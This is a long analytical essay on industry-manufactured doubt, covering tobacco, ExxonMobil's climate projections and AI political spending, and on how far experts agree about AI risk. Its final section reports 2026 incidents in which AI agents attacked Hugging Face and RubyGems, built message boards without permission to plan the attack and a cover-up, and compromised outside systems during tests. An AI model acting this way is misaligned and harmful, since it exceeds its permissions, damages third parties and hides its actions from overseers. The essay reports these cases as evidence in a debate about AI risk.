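The 1969 memo is the most famous of these, but it proves less than people often assume. In the longer passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the author calls doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and says a controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". This proves an intention to start a controversy, but not that the author believed cigarettes were deadly. The court needed other documents for that.

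### The 2006 judgment

The US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations in 1999 under a law written against organised crime. It was a civil case, so no one faced prison. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months. The court heard live testimony from 84 witnesses and received written testimony from 162, along with almost 14,000 exhibits.

Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. They had falsely denied that smoking and second-hand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they designed cigarettes to keep people addicted, and that they marketed to the young. They had also passed off "light" and "low tar" cigarettes as less dangerous, and had suppressed research and documents to hide the truth from the public and protect themselves in court.

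Kessler's judgment draws finer distinctions than the phrase "Big Tobacco lied" suggests. *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (Blackstone Today, 2009) quotes her finding that "different Defendants, at different times" had taken the actions she listed. The government failed to prove its allegation that the companies had deliberately kept less hazardous designs off the market. One manufacturer, Liggett, had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and had helped the authorities against its competitors, so Kessler found that it had left the conspiracy and she placed no restrictions on it.

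The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Philip Morris and its parent company said the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence". The appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. The sanctions were light because the same court had decided during the trial that the government could not use this law to take back the companies' profits.

### ExxonMobil's projections and its public statements

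In 2015 journalists found internal memos in which Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) examined how good the company's science had been. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for temperature forecasts and found 16, made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that the scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic partners, and the other four came from outside researchers.

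A projection counted as accurate if the difference between it and the temperatures that followed was within the margin of statistical error. The result depends on how one tests and counts:

| Test | Of 16 projections | Of 12 separate graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming relative to the actual rise in greenhouse gases | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

This is the source of the often-quoted claim that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from about the same period.

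Wide error bars make this test easier to pass, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a "skill score", which measures how closely a projection followed the observed temperatures. A perfect match scores 100%, and a forecast no better than assuming no change scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, and the independent ones 69%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the temperature measure. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, was poor and overestimated the warming.

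Exxon's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said that projections of the future climate rested on "completely unproven" models or on "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough for anybody to really know how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. But a projection made at Exxon in 1982 implied a difference of 1.3°C. Company scientists had estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced that it had detected a human influence, but in 2004 ExxonMobil still said that uncertainty limited anyone's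 ability to determine the human role.

A company scientist briefed Exxon's management committee in person in 1977, and the 1982 projection was in a briefing that circulated widely among the company's managers. This is strong evidence of what the company had been told, but weaker evidence of what Raymond personally believed in 1999, since a chief executive can read a report and sincerely reject it. The 1988 memo is useful additional evidence because it records a decision about what to emphasise.

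Two of the three authors, Supran and Oreskes, say they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell off fossil fuel shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard funded the work, according to the paper's grant note. A sceptic can fairly mention this, as Techdirt did with the grant to Tristan Harris's organisation. But the documents are in public archives, so anyone who distrusts the authors can repeat the calculations.

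Another difference from the tobacco companies, which accusers tend to leave out, is that ExxonMobil's scientists published much of what they found. Five of the twelve documents containing projections are peer-reviewed papers, and one of these, from 1985, has the highest skill score, 99%. Anyone with access to a good library could have compared that paper with Raymond's remarks without needing leaked documents.

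### Brulle's $900 million

ExxonMobil was not alone in disputing climate science. The sociologist Robert Brulle tried to measure the money behind what he calls the climate change countermovement, a network of American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that oppose action on climate change. His 2014 study is the source of the widely repeated claim that climate denial receives about $900 million a year.

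*Not Just the Koch Brothers*, an announcement from Brulle's university, Drexel, explains how he reached the $900 million figure. He listed 118 organisations and looked for their funding in a database of foundation grants and in the financial reports they file with the US tax authority. He found that 140 foundations gave 91 of these organisations 5,299 grants, worth $558 million in total, between 2003 and 2010. The $900 million is the combined annual income of those 91 organisations, from all sources and for all purposes.

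Most of the groups Brulle counted work on several subjects. Tax filings rarely show how much a group spends on each one, so a think tank with an income of $10 million that spends a twentieth of it on climate adds the full $10 million to Brulle's total, not $500,000. Foundation grants averaged $64 million a year, about 7% of the groups' income, and some of that may also have been for other work. Brulle's data therefore show who supported these groups and how large they were. The amount they spent on disputing climate science is unknown and could be far less than $900 million.

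### The method, step by step

The most influential account of the links between the two campaigns is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes (who also co-wrote the ExxonMobil study) and Erik Conway. They follow a few prominent American physicists from one dispute to the next. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped R.J. Reynolds distribute research money and later co-founded an institute that disputed global warming. Smithsonian Magazine's *Meet the Money Behind the Climate Denial Movement* likewise reports that the tactics were tested on tobacco first and that some of the same people and organisations were involved in both campaigns.

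Put together, the two records show a method with five steps.

Cigarette makers paid for studies through bodies that looked independent. When second-hand smoke became an issue, they set up the Center for Indoor Air Research, partly because they feared that studies under their own names would turn out badly. Companies were deceptive when they hid results they disliked or disguised who had paid. Funding research is not deceptive in itself, and Exxon paid for good climate science.

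**The companies recruited credentialed critics.** Hill's staff searched for doubting scientists, and Frederick Seitz, a former head of the National Academy, carried more weight than any tobacco executive could. Oreskes and Conway think Seitz and his colleagues acted mainly from a Cold War hostility to government regulation, not for money.

**Both industries demanded more proof.** The cigarette makers called for more research in 1954, which was reasonable, but they kept to their "open question" position for more than forty years, long after the research had been done. Raymond wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to justify "drastic measures". Neither he nor the cigarette makers said what evidence would be enough.

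**The tobacco industry presented the result as an open debate.** It sent pamphlets to doctors, politicians and journalists, and persuaded the mass media that responsible reporters had a duty to present both sides, according to a passage by Oreskes and Conway reproduced in LitCharts' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee Quotes in Merchants of Doubt*. This led to false balance, in which journalists report two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

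Tobacco companies tried to delay or prevent regulation. Around 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency was preparing an assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Congressman Thomas Bliley helped carry out a Philip Morris strategy called "sand in the gears", which delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work. They promoted the codes anyway, to head off legislation and gain access to governments.

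Each of these steps can be innocent on its own. Universities take industry money, scientists ask for better data, and companies lobby against rules they think are mistaken. But the steps are also expensive, and the European Environment Agency, in a chapter on second-hand smoke, expects most examples of manufactured doubt to involve corporations because they can afford large, coordinated campaigns. That is a reason to look harder at rich industries, but wealth alone doesn't show that an industry has been dishonest.

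### What made the cases provable

Four kinds of evidence, some of it public from the start, turned suspicion of these companies into a case that outsiders could check: strong independent research, private knowledge that contradicted the companies' public claims, a traceable flow of money, and a regulation that the companies wanted to delay.

| Evidence | Public at the time | Public only later |
|---|---|---|
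| Independent research | Studies of smoking and of the climate | |
| Private knowledge | ExxonMobil's peer-reviewed papers | Tobacco memos, from 1994; Exxon's internal memos, from 2015 |
| Money | Sponsors of the "Frank Statement"; foundation grants in public filings | Lawyers' accounts for tobacco research |
| A rule to delay | The review of second-hand smoke; proposals to cut emissions | Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" plan |

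Evidence of what the cigarette makers privately knew took longest to come out, and the fraud case depended on it. Without it, the companies could have said they had honestly misjudged a difficult question. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm employed by Brown & Williamson, stole some of the company's papers, and an anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" delivered them to Stanton Glantz. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) presented leaked papers of this kind as the first view of the industry's inner workings. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) puts that leak at a few thousand documents. Millions more followed in 1998, when the companies settled with 46 American states, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million.

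Litigation also made the companies stop some of this conduct. The 1998 settlement dissolved their three research and lobbying bodies, and Kessler's ruling barred them from creating new ones in the same form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. But the process was slow, and the public waited about four decades to learn what the company presidents had agreed in 1953. Kessler, quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, recalled that her case had taken seven years, millions of documents and more than 1,000 court orders.

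Someone who suspects an industry today can read the independent research, trace funding disclosed in public filings and see which laws a company is fighting, but learning what its executives privately believe usually takes a leak, a lawsuit or an inside witness. The lack of such evidence does not clear a company, since the cigarette makers would have looked much better in 1960 than they do now. An accuser also cannot assume that the files will be damning. In 1954, a scientist who honestly doubted the link between smoking and cancer could have signed the same statement as an executive who privately accepted it, and newspaper readers could not have told them apart.

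## Money and lobbying in the AI debate

In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum asked whether companies might one day treat warnings about superintelligence as cigarette makers had treated warnings about smoking. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicized scepticism, which is doubt voiced in public for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. Baum accepted that one statement can serve both purposes, and that the sceptics might be right, in which case politicized scepticism could do some good by stopping a bad law. His term depends only on the speaker's motive, whereas denialism, as the Hoofnagles define it, also requires that the question be settled.

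Baum found little politicized scepticism at the time. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and they seldom attacked the researchers they disagreed with. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but he later apologised. There were some hints of other motives. Early AI researchers had lost funding after their grand predictions failed, so their successors had a reason to play down talk of superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had also expressed scepticism, and regulation could have cost both companies money.

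If a campaign did begin, Baum thought it could work even better than the earlier ones. He gave four reasons:

- The people who understand AI best are the ones building it. He compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.
- Many computer scientists were already sceptical without any industry money, which would make them persuasive.
- Nobody can test a system that does not exist, and forecasts about AI have no equivalent of the basic physics behind climate forecasts.
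- Some of the companies own the platforms where people get their news.

Only part of this has proved correct. AI developers turned out to be divided, since Hubinger and Coxon gave their warnings while working at Anthropic or leaving it. The uncertainty about future systems remains, although the Hugging Face break-in confirmed the narrower claim that AI systems have acted against their developers' intentions. Meta, formerly Facebook, still owns some of the world's largest social networks, but its best-documented attempts to influence AI policy have been ordinary donations and lobbying. Baum could not find large sums of money in the debate in 2018, but they are there now, and some come from people who want stricter rules.

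### Election spending in 2026

Four kinds of evidence made the tobacco case provable. The money and the threatened regulation are the easiest of these to find in the AI debate.

The biggest spender against strict regulation is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. The network started in August 2025 and wants a single federal law that would override stricter state laws. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reports that the network raised $50.3 million in 2025. Almost all of this came in four gifts of $12.5 million, from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the firm Andreessen Horowitz. In its filing for January to March 2026, Leading the Future (2026) declared another $25 million.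 This also came from Andreessen and Horowitz, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that compiles the network's filings.

Citation Needed puts the total at $80.8 million, but this seems to count a $5 million transfer between two of the committees twice, and the outside gifts it lists add up to about $76 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives $125 million, which may include pledges. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Brockman cancelled a pledge of a further $25 million.

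Meta put $65 million into four of its own political committees, which backed candidates from both parties, particularly in states that were considering AI laws or a halt to new data centres. Anastasakos cites a *New York Times* report that two of the committees returned $25 million to the company in the summer of 2026. They had been slow to spend it. By June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, had counted only $1.9 million in spending. Meta also spent $5.9 million on lobbying Washington directly in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

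Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has disclosed that it gave the nonprofit $40 million in two equal payments. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Anthropic had given only the first $20 million when the group announced that total in June. The other $60 million or so came from donors most of whom the public can't identify.

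*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. This condition may make little difference in practice, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the remaining donations for campaigning. Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million from six employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

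Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. The table combines spending figures from Citation Needed with results from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, by late October |
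| Spent on Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |
| Competitive races in November | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |

Public First's Democratic arm had spent about another $2.5 million by 1 December, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Bores lost, but Leading the Future gained little from it. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The November results are a poor measure of AI money's influence because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night and would probably have won many of these races anyway.

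By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs that want light regulation have spent $27.9 million in total, and those that want more regulation have spent $44.4 million. The second figure includes two newer groups funded by technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Citation Needed's total for Leading the Future alone is higher than Gage's total for all the groups that want light regulation, so the trackers evidently count differently. Even by that higher figure, supporters of more regulation spent more on candidates. These totals exclude Meta's spending in state politics and any unreported spending by nonprofits.

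Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the election, and compares them to the oil and drug industries. This is a reasonable complaint about rich people's influence on elections, since few voters can give $12.5 million. But the total includes Anthropic's gifts to groups on the pro-safety side, so it overstates the cost of an industry campaign against AI safety.

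### What the advertisements disputed

Most of these advertisements cannot be called manufactured doubt about AI, because they raised no doubts about it. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. A voter who believed these advertisements would have learned nothing false about AI risk, but might not have guessed who paid for them.

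One exception was an advertisement run in Kansas by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports AI. It promoted the technology and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The advertisement attacked regulators' motives but still did not dispute any finding about the technology.

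The record so far therefore fits the last step of the tobacco method, delaying or preventing regulation, much better than the earlier steps. Leading the Future openly opposes particular state laws, which an industry can do while accepting every fact its critics put forward. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the network, would be a better place to look for manufactured doubt. It campaigns against stricter rules and organises what it presents as grassroots support, but does not have to disclose its donors. Hidden funding alone does not show that it has said anything untrue.

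### Company money in AI research

Technology companies already employ many of the leading AI researchers, whereas cigarette makers had to look for scientists. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue that technology companies also fund academics for some of the same reasons that tobacco companies did: to look socially responsible, to influence events and decisions at universities, to affect which questions scientists study, and to find academics who are already sympathetic.

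The ties are certainly extensive. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the same research, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. They add that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

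However, ties this common are poor grounds for accusing individuals. If most professors of computer science have had such a tie, then so have many of those who warn about AI, and a tie that two professors share cannot explain why they disagree. Such ties could still affect the field as a whole. Casper and colleagues describe a study of 100 influential machine learning papers, which mostly emphasised system performance and rarely mentioned users' rights or ethical principles. A field can produce many measurements of what AI does well and few of the damage it does without anyone lying.

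Casper and colleagues also describe a "deny and delay playbook" in which industries facing regulation insist that the evidence is not yet good enough. They print three calls for more evidence with the subjects blacked out and invite readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990, and one from Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues, who opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024.

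The three are hard to tell apart because people with a good reason to ask for more evidence use the same words as people who are stalling. To distinguish them, one has to know how much evidence existed when they asked. The doctor was speaking a year after the Surgeon General's report had established that smoking causes disease. Lofgren and her colleagues said in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence that advanced AI models had led to mass casualties, which was true at the time.

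A stronger argument in the same paper concerns rules that would produce evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A law requiring such reports would supply some of the evidence that sceptics say is missing, so the lack of evidence is a poor reason to oppose it. Outsiders can therefore check whether a person who calls for more evidence also supports the rules that would produce it.

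Casper and colleagues are suspicious of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers who want governments to meet a high standard of evidence before committing to major rules. Five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI firms. The article's publishers later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what these were. The article should have disclosed these ties, which readers would have wanted to know about. But it also called for AI incidents to be reported, though it did not say what part regulators should play. A group trying to hide evidence would be unlikely to call for such reporting. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. Their examples include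 the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no past cases to learn from. This is an argument about statistics, and its merit does not depend on who makes it.

### The "black box" assurance

Andreessen Horowitz is a clearer case of an interested party giving a government false information. In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, held an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* praised open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify, partly because it frees academics from the restrictions companies place on their own platforms. People who want safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can follow how they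 reach their conclusions. The firm told the committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

This was untrue. A language model consists of billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Publishing the numbers lets anyone run the model, but doesn't reveal what the numbers do. In 2023 researchers could interpret small pieces of some models, but they were far from tracing how a large one reasons.

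The same claim appeared in a letter to President Biden. Andreessen, Horowitz, the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the letter. Carmack later said he had not proofread it. He and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, conceded that the claim was false.

Three of the four kinds of evidence are present here. Independent research contradicted the statement, the firm had money invested in AI, and both governments were considering what rules to make. Evidence of private knowledge is missing. Casado's concession shows only what he believed when he made it, and a careless sentence pasted into two documents would have left the same public record as a deliberate lie. Without internal documents like those Judge Kessler read, it is fair to say only that the "black box" statement was false and convenient for the firm, and that people with the expertise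 to know better signed it.

The statement is also hard to reconcile with a 2024 essay by Casado, which Casper and colleagues quote. He wrote that governments should make new rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. But those risks are hard to measure partly because nobody can see how the models work. If that problem is unsolved, a government that waits to understand the risks may wait a long time.

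### Executives who warn about their own products

A more basic difficulty with the tobacco comparison is that the heads of some AI companies have warned about their own technology. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The cigarette companies, by contrast, told the public in January 1954 that their product was not harmful. The nearest tobacco equivalent to an AI company that warns about AI is Liggett, which eventually broke with the other cigarette makers. However, Liggett did so after decades of denial, while the AI executives gave their warning before the harm had happened.

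The comparison with tobacco and climate denial therefore fits some parts of the AI industry better than others. It fits Andreessen Horowitz best, because the firm has played down a risk and its founders finance a campaign against the rules meant to deal with it. It partly fits Meta, since Baum gave Zuckerberg as an example of a corporate sceptic and the company has funded candidates who suit it. Anthropic says publicly that its technology could be catastrophic, and it funds people who want to regulate that technology. People may still think it reckless to build the technology at all, but that is a different accusation from denial.

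OpenAI falls in between. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 statement, while its president, Greg Brockman, has been one of the two largest funders of Leading the Future. Koltai links to an October 2026 Reuters report that Brockman was urging safeguards on AI while the group he funds opposed regulation. This may be an example of what Cohen called implicatory denial. Brockman could reply that he prefers one national rule to fifty different ones. The strength of that reply depends on how strict a national rule he would accept.

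These differences also affect what investigators should look for. A damaging memo from Andreessen Horowitz would show that the firm privately thought AI was more dangerous than it said, while one from Anthropic would show that its leaders privately thought AI was less dangerous than they say and were exaggerating the risk to sell a product or shape a law.

### The charge that the warnings serve the industry

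Critics such as Seymour, Ball and AlgorithmWatch suspect that warnings about AI risk are self-serving. In 2018, Baum had already suggested that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

Critics on the right charge that AI companies want regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve it instead of the public. A large company may welcome an expensive licensing scheme, for example, if it can afford the lawyers and its smaller rivals can't. Other critics charge that companies use their warnings about AI to escape rules. Both charges treat the warnings as self-interested,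 but they predict opposite behaviour, so someone who accepts both will take anything a company does as confirmation.

Some evidence counts against the broad version, in which the industry invented the danger. In 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed, the statistician I. J. Good described how machines might design ever better machines. He said such a machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, but only if it were docile enough to stay under control. AI companies and their investors also disagree on the message. If warnings of extinction were good for business in general, Andreessen and Horowitz would have little reason to give $50 million to a network that opposes politicians who act on those warnings.

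A narrower version of the argument, that particular companies take advantage of a danger others identified, is more plausible and harder to refute. One way to assess it is to look at what the rules would cost the company that supports them. Public First spent most heavily on behalf of a co-author of the RAISE Act, which applies to the largest AI developers, including Anthropic, and exempts small start-ups. The Act is therefore a poor way to crush start-ups, though it could still hurt a large rival that takes less care over safety. A company can also profit from a rule that is good for everyone else. A law requiring seat belts, for example, would benefit their manufacturers and also make drivers safer.

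If the extinction warnings were meant to make the public like AI companies, they have not worked. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, and Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped the Democrats to win. The warnings do not explain all of this opposition, since a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that most Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. The theory that the warnings are marketing is also chiefly about investors, who may be impressed by the same warnings that frighten voters.

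The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and published their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. If the complaint were right, those who read about catastrophe should have become less worried about problems such as bias.

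Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained much greater than their concern about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one danger means less about another. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public said just after reading headlines, and the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms is often about politicians and newspapers. A legislature has limited time, so a hearing on extinction might still displace one on biased software even if every voter cared about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study this, so people who make the complaint about politicians or newspapers need other evidence.

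### What a funding link can show

Sacks has also attacked the money behind the warnings, pointing to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation has for years been a leading funder of research and advocacy on AI risk. Yampolskiy makes the same kind of argument about sceptics' salaries and stock options, and if money discredits the sceptics in his survey, it also discredits the researchers Open Philanthropy funds.

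Funding does not settle the question for either group. Exxon's money gave outsiders a reason to check its scientists' projections, which proved to be good. Knowing who paid for a claim helps a reader decide how far to trust it without checking, but the source of the money matters much less once someone has checked.

Suppose a reader thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an independent expert calls it safe. If such experts say this about 80% of safe products and 20% of dangerous ones, the reader should now be 80% confident that the product is safe. Now suppose the speaker is instead a company spokesman, who says this about 95% of safe products and 90% of dangerous ones. The reader's confidence should then be only about 51%. The spokesman's statement is very weak evidence that the product is safe, but it gives no reason to think the product is dangerous, so the reader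 would also be wrong to conclude that it must be dangerous because the company denies it.

This applies to an executive's warnings as well as to reassurances. Someone who believes that Amodei would talk about catastrophe whether or not he expected one should ignore what he says and judge the probability of catastrophe from the arguments of people with no commercial interest in AI. Seymour and Ball may be right about executives' motives, but that would not show that AI is safe.

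Funding can distort a debate without anyone being dishonest. A foundation that believes in AI risk will tend to hire and support people who already believe in it, just as Hill & Knowlton sought out scientists who were already doubters. Each of them may be sincere, and some may be right. But the number of people who hold the view professionally will depend partly on how much money was available, as will the number of sceptics in corporate laboratories. Sacks's point about Open Philanthropy is therefore a fair reason to be cautious when someone cites the number of AI safety researchers as proof that experts agree.

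## How far experts agree about AI risk

The number of AI safety researchers is a poor measure of expert opinion, since many of them entered the field because they were already worried. Counting engineers at AI companies biases the measure the other way. The evidence for each of the five claims and surveys of experts are better guides to whether any claim is settled enough that rejecting it counts as denial.

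### What a scientific consensus is

A scientific consensus requires more than a large majority. Agreement among experts is strong evidence for a claim when they know the subject, separate kinds of evidence have led them to the same conclusion, and predictions based on that conclusion have come true. If a thousand people all rely on one faulty measurement, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the measurement itself.

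Climate science does well on all these counts. Thermometers, satellites and shrinking glaciers each show warming. Greenhouse theory predicts that the upper atmosphere will cool while the air below it warms, whereas a brighter sun would heat both. Instruments have recorded this cooling. ExxonMobil had reason to want a different answer, but its scientists' projections were close to those of academics and governments.

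The well-known figure of 97% comes mainly from a 2013 study led by John Cook, who also wrote the list of denialist tactics for Skeptical Science. His team read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming or global climate change, published between 1991 and 2011. About two thirds took no position on the cause. Of the rest, 97% accepted that humans were causing recent warming. A paper on coral, for example, doesn't need to restate the cause of warming, so silence doesn't imply doubt, though critics have objected to leaving out the papers that took no position. When Cook's team asked authors to rate their own papers, far fewer chose "no position", and 97% of the papers that did take a position again accepted the human cause.

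All this agreement concerns one finding, that human activity is causing the warming. Scientists are less certain how much warming will follow. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would likely cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming. The 97% figure also doesn't show whether a carbon tax is better than a subsidy for wind farms, and someone can accept the finding and still oppose climate treaties.

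### What AI systems can do

The claim that AI is highly capable and improving is the easiest of the five to check, and experts have tended to bring their forecasts forward. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers in autumn 2023 when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The combined forecast gave even odds within 27 years. Two years later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) saw a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers in 2022 gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and that only a year later the date had moved up to 2047.

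At least one forecast over a shorter period looks too low. METR, the group whose measurements Bregman cites, also tracks the length of programming tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In April 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on its panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

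Sceptics can still point to real failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's abilities as "jagged". Late in 2025, leading systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Such failures matter to anyone thinking of using AI in a hospital, but they do not support the view that AI is incompetent or that progress has stopped.

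Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically before 2030. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), only 27% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that existing methods could produce a system better at science than the best human scientists. Doubting that today's methods will lead to superintelligence is therefore a respectable position, though that poll is now quite old for this subject.

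### What the 2026 incidents established

AI developers themselves now support the claim that their systems have already acted against their intentions. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three outside organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much larger search. Futrelle adds that Meta disclosed a case, and that OpenAI admitted its agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a widely used software repository. OpenAI calls its agents' activity at RubyGems "benign", but the researchers who discovered it say the agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried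 to steal credentials.

These incidents differ in how much they show about disobedience. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, they had a real connection. The models attacked real targets during an exercise that called for attacks. Anthropic certainly did not intend this, but The Next Web is right that no model decided to break out. The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence of disobedience, because OpenAI's agents built message boards without permission and used them to plan both the attack and a cover-up.

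A system without malice can also pursue an aim that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. It had learned to reach a location, which during training had looked the same as learning to collect the coin. The example is harmless, but it shows why developers cannot be sure what a system has learned just because it passed its tests.

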